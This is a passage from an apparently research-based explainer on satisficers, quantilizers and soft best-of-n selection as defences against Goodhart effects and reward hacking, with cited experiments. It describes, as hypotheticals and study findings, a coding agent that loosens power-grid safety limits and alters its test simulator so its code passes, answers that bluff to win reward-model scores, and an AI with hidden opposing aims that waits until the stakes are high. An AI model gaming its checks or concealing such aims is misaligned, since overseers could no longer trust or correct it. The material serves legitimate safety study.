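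The theorem also requires that an agent be able to pick a final outcome and then bring it about. An agent that picks its movements at random can't do this, and it gets Pac-Man killed early. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a random destination. They also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, where the 2015 learning algorithm DQN never left the first room. No choice of rewards could redirect DQN to outcomes in other rooms, so the argument did not apply. They expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable.

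The result's main weakness as a prediction about real systems is that "most" refers to rearrangements of scores, and designers do not choose among those at random. Most rearrangements of the goal "she has her deposit in three years" are goals that nobody would write, such as one that gives a high score to a balance of exactly $17,203. Turner and Tadepalli state that their results don't prove that people will build AI agents that seek power over the world.

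The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related criticism of the wider argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates three claims: that power would help agents reach many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the leading arguments, including the theorems, do not establish the third claim. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

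This is a good reason not to infer a catastrophe from the *Pac-Man* result. It is less reassuring about a bare satisficer, because Thorstad's restraint comes from the other things he values. An assistant that checks only whether a projected return reaches 4% has no other values.

### Is every coherent agent a maximizer?

Some critics think the search for non-maximizing agents rests on a confusion. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that if an agent's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some function. An agent that violates these conditions may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. These critics conclude that a capable agent will maximize something, so designers should worry about what it maximizes.

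The objection is correct about capped scores. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that an agent whose score is 1 for enough and 0 for less is a maximizer of that score. Armstrong agreed that this kind of satisficer is already a maximizer and that the other kind tends to become one.

But an agent can behave as if it maximizes a function without searching for the function's maximum. Every program maximizes a function that equals 1 when the program does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. For a program that always prints the number 7, the function equals 1 when it prints 7 and 0 when it does anything else. We can't use such a function to predict what a program will do, because we have to know the behaviour before we can define the function. The danger discussed so far comes from agents that search through plans for the highest value of a score about the world, and the theorem does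 not show that every coherent agent does this.

The agent that orders paving stones also breaks the consistency conditions. It accepts 50 stones and rejects both 100 and 0, yet it accepts an even chance of 100 or 0. No function of the number of stones has expected values that fit this pattern, because a mixture of two bad outcomes can't be as good as a good one. A trader still can't exploit the agent by selling it the gamble and then charging it to swap 100 stones for 50. The agent remembers its revised target. Once the clearance seller turns out to have stones, the agent aims at 100, so it has no reason to pay for the swap.

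This leaves open whether someone could exploit such an agent in other ways. Developers might also remove its inconsistencies if these made it lose money. The objection is strongest as a warning that an agent can start with a threshold and end up without one, but it does not show that a threshold is impossible.

### When the level is too high

All three designs assume that someone has chosen a sensible level. A level that is too high can make an agent restless or drive it towards extremes. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied this with an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose success rates it does not know. The agent values each option at

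(share of past trials) × (average result − aspiration level)

and takes the option with the highest value. If an option's average is above the level, the value is positive and grows as the agent uses the option more, so the agent tends to stay with it. If every average is below the level, all the values are negative, and those of rarely tried options are closest to zero. The agent therefore keeps going back to them.

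The same formula can also be read as a way to estimate success rates. Adding the aspiration level to an option's value gives a weighted average of the option's observed success rate and the aspiration level. The smaller the option's share of the agent's trials, the closer this estimate is to the aspiration level. In effect, the agent assumes that options it has tried relatively little are just about good enough.

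Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 50%. With a level of 65%, the agent should settle on the better option. With a level of 100%, neither option is good enough, so the agent moves towards a balance in which its values for the two are equal. It then spends two-sevenths of its trials on the worse option, however long it continues, and gets about 86 fewer successes per 1,000 trials than if it always chose the better one.

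Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options whose success rates they drew at random. With the aspiration level at 100%, the agent's losses compared with always using the best option kept growing steadily. A version that lowered its level as evidence came in, much as Simon's 1955 model did, lost less. There is no proof that the new rule for lowering the level is the best one, and the simulations covered only success-or-failure results with fixed rates.

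In the fund example, a level of 13% would be out of reach. In the long run, the same rule would keep the money in the leveraged fund about 61% of the time, because that fund falls short by the least, and would move it among the other five the rest of the time. An agent whose score has a cap it can't reach would keep looking for a slightly better chance. Dima and colleagues avoid the problem by checking at the start whether the aspiration is within reach, but the agent then needs a good model of the world before it acts.

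### What each design still needs

The main benefit of a threshold is that it leaves room for designers to add other requirements. A maximizer usually has one best plan, so any requirement that rules out that plan lowers its score. A satisficer with five acceptable funds can give up the leveraged one and still fully meet its goal. Designers have to choose these other requirements themselves, because the threshold doesn't determine them.

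| Design | Extremes that still get through | What designers have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any plan whose expected score reaches a level | Long-shot gambles, the leveraged fund, becoming or building a maximizer | A way to choose among acceptable plans that uses more than the score, and limits on self-modification and delegation |
| Maximize the chance of a capped score | Endless precautions for a little more certainty | A full price for effort and side effects, or a range of probabilities that counts as enough |
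| Make an expected total meet a target | Mixtures of extreme plans that average out | Limits on the spread of results and on the means used, an accurate model, and a target within reach |

The limit on delegation may be the hardest of these to write. A simple ban on building maximizers would cover even an ordinary program that finds the cheapest flight, and an assistant that could never use such a program would not be much help. The ban would have to separate harmless searches from dangerous ones, based on what the search can affect and whether it stops when the task is done.

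## What happens to each kind of agent when its objective is wrong?

A maximizer will choose a bad option if an error gives that option the highest score. Quantilizers and satisficers can avoid most of the resulting harm if the error affects only options that are rare in ordinary conduct. If the scores of ordinary options are also wrong, both may do worse than an agent that just copies people.

### Three answers to a question

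*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes a language model that can give three possible answers to a question. The true value of each answer is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy score gives 60% of the weight to this probability and 40% to a feature that human raters reward by mistake, perhaps a confident tone.

| Answer | Base probability | True value | Mistakenly rewarded feature | Proxy score |
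|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bluff | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score looks reliable on ordinary output because the model gives one of the first two answers 98% of the time, and the score ranks those two correctly. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the correlation between score and true value is about 0.88, even though the bluff has the highest score and the lowest true value.

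Gans calculates the true value for an agent that copies the base and for one that maximizes the score. The other rows below, which are not in the paper, extend the example to milder agents by simple arithmetic on the same numbers.

| Agent | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| Copy of the base | 0.743 |
| Maximizer | 0.40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 0.40 |
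| Satisficer, level 0.6, draws from the base | 0.88 |
| Satisficer, level 0.6, picks evenly | 0.65 |
| Satisficer, level 0.63 | 0.40 |

With q = 0.5, the quantilizer samples from the top-ranked 50% of the base distribution. The bluff makes up 2 percentage points of that and the good answer makes up the other 48, so the quantilizer bluffs 4% of the time. It bluffs 20% of the time with q = 0.1 and always with q = 0.02. When q is below about 0.064, copying the base distribution is better than quantilizing.

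The two satisficers with a level of 0.6 accept the same two answers, the good one and the bluff. The one that draws in proportion to the base probabilities rarely bluffs, while the one that picks evenly bluffs half the time and does worse than the base. Raising the level to 0.63 leaves the bluff as the only acceptable answer. So the level and the way of choosing matter as much as the decision to satisfice.

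A satisficer that draws from the base is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base that passes, here 51%. Its designer sets the passing level directly, instead of setting q and letting the level follow as a quantilizer's designer would, so a small change to the level can cut the share from 51% to 2% without anyone noticing.

If the score equalled the true value, the milder agents would do worse than the maximizer. The maximizer would get 0.9 and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 would get 0.894. A satisficer with a level of 0.5 that drew from the base would get only 0.75, because it would accept the mediocre answer too.

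### What counts as a catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe if it has a fixed objective that is wrong and judges it only by outcomes. The argument doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, for example by how closely the agent imitates people.

The paper defines a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two values, each of which is the best expected value that one kind of ignorant agent can reach. The first kind knows nothing about the world or about what its designers want. For example, a humanoid robot that runs on a random, untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. The best expected value for this kind of agent is the "contemporary value", which is roughly the value of leaving things as they are. The second kind understands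 the world very well but maximizes an arbitrary score. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange its surroundings to fit a meaningless pattern. The best expected value here is the "primordial value", which the paper takes to be close to zero.

Suppose a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software for a power grid, and scores the agent on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A severe blackout becomes much more likely. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code. The company could close both loopholes once it knew about them, but there may be far too many others to list in advance.

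### How much a safe objective has to say

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a proxy must carry about the true objective if a maximizer is to stay above the catastrophe threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the probability that a capable agent can reach the outcome most likely to be within its reach. D is a KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the safety the designers require with the safety they would get from an arbitrary goal.

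In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose an arbitrary goal leads to a safe outcome one time in 1,024, and the designers want a safe outcome at least 90% of the time. D is then about 8.5 bits. The designers have to multiply this by 1/p because they write the objective before the agent learns which outcomes are possible. If the highest-scoring outcome is out of reach, the agent pursues the next-highest-scoring one, which also has to be safe. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the objective has to be right about a million situations, which takes at least 8.5 million bits.

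That is only about a megabyte, which any AI developer could supply. But for the coding agent that Marklund and colleagues describe, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one history might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of alternatives. D, however, measures the information needed to find some safe history, which may be much less than the information needed to write one out. The two are similar only if almost every possible history is unsafe. That is plausible for random strings of data, but harder to judge for the futures a real agent might bring about.

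The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a blackout that starts a minute later. Theorem 2 relaxes this by sorting outcomes into known clusters with one value each. The result then depends on whether the agent can reach a cluster, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this would usually be about as hard as reaching a single outcome in it. Their argument seems weak for broad clusters such as "the grid runs much as it did last year", which the agent could reach in nearly every environment. If the designers can describe such a cluster, 1/p falls to about 1 and the minimum becomes trivial.

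The result therefore works better as a warning about objectives that nobody can summarize in a few broad categories than as proof that every simple objective is deadly. It also assumes that the designers never revise the objective. An agent that asked about doubtful outcomes or kept learning from its designers' reactions would not need all the information at the start.

### Some pressure, but not too much

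Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, and chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence of P from the starting distribution).

λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent stays at the starting distribution, and as λ grows it approaches a maximizer. Theorem 3 shows that however few bits the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a better result than the starting distribution. The only condition is that policies drawn from the starting distribution sometimes differ in true value.

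Under the same formula, an agent choosing among Gans's three answers gives each one with a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(λ × score). The expected true value of its answer starts at 0.743, peaks at about 0.86 when λ is near 30, falls to 0.78 at λ = 100 and 0.55 at λ = 200, and approaches 0.40 as λ increases further.

For this kind of agent, the first small increase in pressure helps whenever the score and the true value are positively correlated under the base. Designers can check this on a sample of ordinary outputs. But they can't work out where the peak is from the correlation, because that depends on the bluff. The bluff would turn up about twice in a sample of 100 answers, but if its base probability were one in a million, they would almost certainly miss it.

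Theorem 3 doesn't locate the peak either. To prove it, Marklund and colleagues construct a suitable proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise, then show that the value rises as λ increases from zero. A developer who already has a proxy, whose errors are far from random, learns only that a good combination exists.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) proposes setting the selection pressure separately for each prompt. The method samples several answers and estimates how their scores are spread near the top. It selects strongly when high scores are rare, because a rare high scorer may really be better, and more cautiously when many answers score near the maximum. It did better than fixed rules in the paper's tests, but it uses only the scores. If the good answer and the bluff swapped true values, maximizing would go from the worst policy to the best, but the scores would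 stay the same.

### When staying close to the base fails

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict people's ratings and the language model learns to score well on it. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, they usually penalize the KL divergence between the trained model P and the base model Q:

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

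In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The base then produces an output whose score is more than a million points too high once in 10¹⁸ times. A model that produces such outputs once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the base, raises its average score by at least 100 points. Because the change affects so few outputs, the KL divergence is only about 0.003, and people get almost exactly what the base would have given them. If the probability of an error larger than t were e^(−t) instead, raising the average error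 by 100 points would require a KL divergence of at least 95, which the penalty would easily prevent.

Such policies exist whenever the scores are heavy-tailed, but training may not find them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked light-tailed, though they warn that future ones may not be.

A quantilizer's 1/q limit prevents this. With q = 0.01, no output can become more than 100 times as likely, so an error with a base probability of one in 10¹⁸ remains negligible. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, a family of measures that runs from KL to the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output becomes more likely. They prove that limits on measures beyond KL keep the expected score bounded for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

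Another member of the family uses the chi-squared divergence, which squares the changes in probability. In the example above, the chi-squared divergence would be about 10 billion, while the KL divergence was 0.003. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a chi-squared penalty on changes in how often an agent visits each situation can guarantee that the true objective improves.

Limiting the score an agent seeks does not guarantee true value. Suppose that 10% of funds are good, with a projected return of 6%, and the rest are ordinary, with a projected return of 4%. One projection in 1,000, for good and ordinary funds alike, contains a typing error that adds 50 percentage points. A satisficer with a level of 6% picks at random from the funds projected to return at least that much, and gets a good one 99% of the time. If its designers raise the level to 20%, only funds with typing errors pass,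 and 10% of those are good, so the satisficer does no better than if it had picked at random from all the funds.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the level eventually brings the average true value back down to the base's average. A quantilizer makes the same selection, so shrinking q has the same effect. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising with the level.

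Independence between the scorer's errors and true value matters a great deal here. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes fairly large, light-tailed errors about middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet at very high scores, middling options that were scored too high outnumber excellent ones, and the average true value again falls back to that of the base.

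The result is worse when errors inflate the scores of bad options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options, so stronger selection drives the true value towards its minimum. In this example, the true value falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so tail weight alone does not determine how dangerous the score is.

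Capping the score removes the reward for enormous errors, but some true objectives also have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to care about gains or losses beyond its cap.

### Errors among ordinary options

A mild agent easily avoids the bluff because the base model hardly ever gives it. Suppose the raters also prefer the mediocre answer to the good one, perhaps because it is more flattering, so that these two swap scores. The quantilizer's expected true value falls to 0.59 with q = 0.5 and 0.56 with q = 0.1. A satisficer with a level of 0.6 that draws from the base also gets 0.59. Copying the base still gives 0.743, which is better than the quantilizer does with any q below 1. A mild agent stays close to the base, but here even a small shift toward higher-scored answers lowers the expected true value.

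The fund assistant has the same problem with the balanced fund, which is a fairly common choice among advisers. Making the assistant milder would help only by bringing its choices closer to those of the advisers.

A satisficer can also have an accurate score but the wrong level, as when the 4% level ruled out the money-market fund. Given Gans's answers and a perfectly accurate score, a satisficer with a level of 0.35 would accept even the bluff, and one with a level of 0.95 would accept nothing. Setting the level well requires knowing roughly what is achievable and what is good enough under the true objective, and the score does not supply that knowledge.

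If the score is nearly right about every option, designers have little reason to give up maximizing. Suppose each score is within 0.05 of the true value. The maximizer's choice can score at most 0.05 too high and the best option at most 0.05 too low, so the maximizer loses at most 0.1. The satisficer with a level of 0.5 lost 0.15 even when the scores were exactly right.

It is hard to know that the error is small everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error may look small on tested examples but be much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. A test on ordinary outputs can therefore support mild optimization, which stays mostly among such outputs, without supporting maximization.

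### An AI that may work against its user

So far the agent has followed its score faithfully, but an AI system might have hidden aims that conflict with its designers'. Such a system could choose harmful answers from the acceptable set. If any answer that scored at least 0.6 were acceptable, it could bluff every time and still pass.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study how to limit an AI whose alignment is unknown. In their model, the AI wants either exactly what the designer wants or the opposite, and the designer can't tell which. The AI decides which patients get a treatment. Each patient it helps counts as +1 and each patient it harms as −1.

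Suppose a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500. Without the AI, the designer's best choice is to treat nobody, because treating everyone would harm 100 more patients than it would help. The designer could instead set a quota and let the AI choose which patients to treat.

| Limits on the AI | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 |
| Quota of 200, any data | +200 | −200 |
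| Quota of 400, any data | +400 | −400 |
| Quota of 150, restricted data | +150 | −50 |

With unrestricted data, halving the quota halves both the possible gain and the possible loss. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when a designer relies on quotas alone, each unit of possible gain always comes with one unit of possible loss.

In the last row, the designer gives the AI only data that can't single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. The AI may still be able to tell from the data which patients are certain to benefit, but there can be at most 150 of them. The other 750 then have a one-in-three chance each, which accounts for the remaining 250 who would benefit. An aligned AI treats the 150 certain cases and helps them all. A misaligned one treats 150 of the others, helping 50 and harming 100, for a net loss of 50. The possible gain is now three times the possible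 loss.

Whenever the designer wants some protection but still relies on the AI, the best restriction is lopsided. For groups that are unlikely to benefit, it lets the AI learn who would clearly gain but not who would clearly suffer. For groups that are likely to benefit, it does the reverse. A cautious designer should also rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is close to 50%, because restrictions on data work best there. A group with a 10% chance can't have a floor above 10%, so a hostile AI could still find many patients to harm.

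This is awkward to apply to the fund assistant. If most customers shouldn't own the stock fund, the brokerage would have to hide from the assistant which customers the fund would hurt most, yet reasonable care requires an adviser to find that out. The brokerage could do so itself, by using a simple rule to exclude anyone who will need the money soon and then showing the assistant only the remaining customers.

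Fudenberg and Liang assume the designer can freely limit what the data reveal. A capable AI might infer a patient's risk from data that looked harmless, and the guarantee would then fail. Their model also covers only one round of decisions and leaves out partly misaligned AIs. Over many rounds, a designer could learn from the results, though an AI willing to wait might behave well until the stakes were high.

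### Which errors each agent can withstand

| What is wrong | Maximizer | Quantilizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors on every option | Gets close to the best result | Gives up some value for little extra safety | Gets at least its level, minus the error |
| Large errors only on options that are rare in the base | Picks one if it scores highest | Limits expected harm to 1/q times the base's | Seldom picks one if the level is moderate and it draws from the base |
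| Rare, enormous errors unrelated to true value | Picks the largest error | Does well at a moderate q, then falls back to the base's average as q shrinks | Follows the same pattern as its level rises, if it draws from the base |
| Errors among ordinary options | Picks the top score, right or wrong | Can do worse than the base at every q below 1 | Can do worse than the base even at a moderate level |
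| A badly chosen setting | Has no level to set | Stays too close to the base or selects mostly errors | Accepts poor options, accepts only errors, or finds nothing |
| Harmful conduct that is common in the base | Is affected only if the score rewards it | May repeat it up to 1/q times as often | May repeat it if it draws from the base |
| Hidden aims that oppose the user's | Does as much harm as it can | Keeps its guarantee only if something outside the AI controls the draw | Can pick the most harmful acceptable option |

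## What have experiments with limited optimization found?

Limiting how hard a system pursues its score usually helps when the scorer's errors are among the few highest-scoring options. Experiments with language models and a simulated robot found moderate gains, but developers need a separate measure of true quality to choose a good limit. There is less evidence for agents built to aim for a good-enough result. They worked in very simple environments but struggled in slightly harder ones.

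### How developers vary the pressure

With best-of-n, developers vary the optimization pressure by changing n. The KL divergence from the base model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 draws and 5.9 for 1,000, so this limit grows slowly as n increases. When developers instead train a model against a score, they can change the weight of the KL penalty or stop training early.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained reward models to imitate a fixed one that stood in for true quality, then optimized against the imitations. As they optimized more strongly, the fixed model's scores for the selected answers first rose and then fell.

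Gans's three answers, of which the bluff scores highest and is worth least, show where this shape comes from.

| Answers drawn | Chance of returning the good answer | Chance of returning the bluff | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 67% | 33% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 36% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 500 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 0.40 |

Up to the fourth draw, extra answers mostly replace a mediocre answer with the good one. After that, few mediocre answers are left to replace, so each further draw mainly adds a chance of finding a bluff.

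### Softer selection

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak of this curve the hacking threshold. Not every faulty scorer produces a peak, because true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and rise later.

Their main remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, all n answers are equally likely to be picked. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

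For a controlled test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and scored them with a reward model, which served as the faulty scorer. They set the true quality of most responses equal to the score, but for the top few percent they made true quality fall as the score rose. When the fault affected only the top 5%, soft selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n, starting at around 50 draws. That threshold makes sense because 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top 5%, compared with 23% for five draws.

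In a second test, Khalaf and colleagues used errors that arose naturally. They trained very small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ recovered the peak in the runs where true quality rose and then fell. When the small model disagreed with the larger one throughout, the best setting was no selection.

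Tuning n in ordinary best-of-n also reached the peak, so the soft version has no special advantage here. Most of the benefit comes from stopping at the right optimization pressure, which Goldilocks' Law also recommends but doesn't specify. Khalaf and colleagues find the right pressure only by scoring a sample of answers with the true reward. In practice that would mean using a stronger model or a more expensive reward model once for calibration. Developers without such a model would have to guess λ, just as they would have to guess n.

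The experiments also included a variant that draws a random number of answers from a Poisson distribution and keeps the best. It has only one parameter, and when scores are spread evenly it comes very close to the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. Developers could use it to try different penalty strengths without training a new model for each.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested selection on a simulated robot arm. The arm's model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a verifier simulated each for five control steps. The verifier's score gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The robot carried out the movement with the highest score and then planned again.

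The researchers put errors only into the verifier. In one version it misjudged the positions of objects by about 10 centimetres, and in two others its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 cases ten times each, and counted a run as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking any safety constraint. Without any selection, 43.8% of runs were safe completions, and the robot broke a constraint in 10.3%.

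| Error in the verifier | Best of 75: safe completions | Best of 75: violations | Soft selection from 75: safe completions | Soft selection from 75: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 4.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection at four strengths, 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. Higher strengths follow the scores more closely. The soft results in the table use strength 2 for wrong positions, 16 for the weak arm and 8 for the strong arm. No single strength gave both the most safe completions and the fewest violations for every type of error. Selection that is too sharp follows overestimated scores, while selection that is too soft discards correct information in the scores. The right balance depends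 on how much of that information is correct, which differed between the errors. Random position errors of 10 centimetres probably scramble the ranking of small movements, while an arm that is somewhat too strong may leave much of it intact.

The improvement over no selection is fairly solid, at 8 or 9 percentage points for the two arm errors. The improvement from softness over best-of-75 is less certain because it was at most 4.4 points, at settings picked from several. With 600 runs per setting, a difference between two settings has a standard error of about 3 points.

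Surprisingly, soft selection with a faulty verifier completed slightly more tasks safely in the table than hard selection with a perfect one. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it may also arise because the "perfect" verifier's score is still a proxy. The verifier correctly predicts only the next five control steps of a task that can last up to 200.

With faulty verifiers, the robot performed slightly better on average with 75 candidates than with none, but its results worsened on some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving a simulated person, with the arm modelled as too strong, safe completions fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, though this decline also appeared when they did more runs.

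One safeguard is to discard every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe. The researchers applied this filter to saved decisions from the runs with wrong object positions. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions where the chosen movement was unsafe rose from 95 to 161. A larger set of candidates was more likely to include an unsafe movement that the verifier predicted to be safe, and no filter that uses the same predictions can catch those. The fund assistant would have the same problem if it rejected funds with large past losses, because a fund that opened just after a crash would pass.

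Reweighting safety and progress to suit each error was not a general fix either. It raised safe completions in those hard tasks to 86%, but made results worse overall when the simulated arm was too weak. For the position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and both safe completions and violations went up.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Soft selection applies the same caution to every high score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of answers that look unlike those the scorer usually handles.

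The method measures unfamiliarity with a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so a large prediction error suggests that an answer is unfamiliar. The method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result.

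Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and also tested it on the harder maths problems in MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning.

| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K: peak, then at 512 | MATH-500: peak, then at 512 | BigBench-Hard: peak, then at 512 |
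|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Score minus the penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised peak performance, which a smaller n could not have done. On the two harder sets, the reward model's score did more harm than good. The best policy was to ignore it and choose the most familiar answer, so only reducing its influence would have been the wrong fix.

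Choosing the most familiar of 512 answers still maximizes a score. It works because this new score is harder to exploit on these questions, but it should fail where typical answers are wrong. For example, if a model usually recommends the balanced fund, that recommendation would score as very familiar even when it is wrong.

Some of the gain may also come from detecting answers that omit something the instructions asked for, which is useful but easier than detecting bad reasoning. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a long wrong answer ranked first out of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th with the penalty. The answer lacked the final line that the instructions asked for, and they think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar.

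Larger versions of the network predicted the activations more accurately but unexpectedly gave worse results, because they also predicted the activations for strange answers well. Predicting the activations of a random network, a standard technique for detecting novelty, helped much less.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) applies similar pessimism during training. An agent gives less weight to a reward when several copies of its value estimate disagree, or when the people rating its behaviour do. In grid worlds and simulated walking tasks, with three simulated annotators as the raters, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with standard methods. The method relies on errors being largest where there is disagreement, which isn't always the case, since three advisers who all forgot about bad years would agree about the leveraged fund.

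### Where the scorer goes wrong

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by using a method that cannot move far from the base model, such as rewriting the prompt instead of retraining. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares training, selection and prompting in a small calculation with five possible outputs. The calculation involves no language model, so every number is exact, but it represents training and prompting only with simple mathematical stand-ins. The stand-in for training can shift probability freely between outputs, while the one for prompting can shift it only along one fixed direction and up to a limit.

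Wahi tested two faulty scorers, one that overrates two rare, poor outputs and another that overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table shows the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the last column is calculated from Wahi's figures.

| Method | Rare outputs overrated | Most common output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Training | Peaks at 0.67, ends at 0.40 | Ends at 0.09 |
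| Best-of-n | Peaks at 0.68, falls to 0.10 | Falls towards 0 |
| Prompting | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

With the first scorer, the restricted method looks safest because it can't concentrate on the rare bad outputs. With the second, it ends with a lower true reward than the unrestricted method at the strongest settings Wahi tried. The worthless output was already common, so a little optimization was enough to reach it. Even picking the better-scoring of two answers would cut the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18.

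Five invented outputs are enough to refute the idea that a restricted method is safe by itself, since one counterexample would do, but they can't show how often real scorers fail in the second way. Wahi also reports a case from a production system that used a language model as a judge. A change to the prompt raised the judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

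A developer who uses early stopping may stop too late if they wait for the score to level off, because true quality can start falling while the score is still rising. Wahi recommends withholding some independent evidence of quality from the optimizer.

### Training agents to be mild

All of these methods restrain a system that still tries to maximize its score. Far fewer experiments have tested agents whose decision rule is itself milder than maximizing.

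Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simple control tasks with faulty scores. In the first, a car had to get over a hill, but its score only measured how far right it was. The second scored a one-legged hopping robot on how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball. People demonstrated each task, and the quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction q of the demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01.

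Agents trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand slope, the hopper leaned forward and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true objective in every task, but imitating all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing in the car and pinball tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only at q = 0.01.

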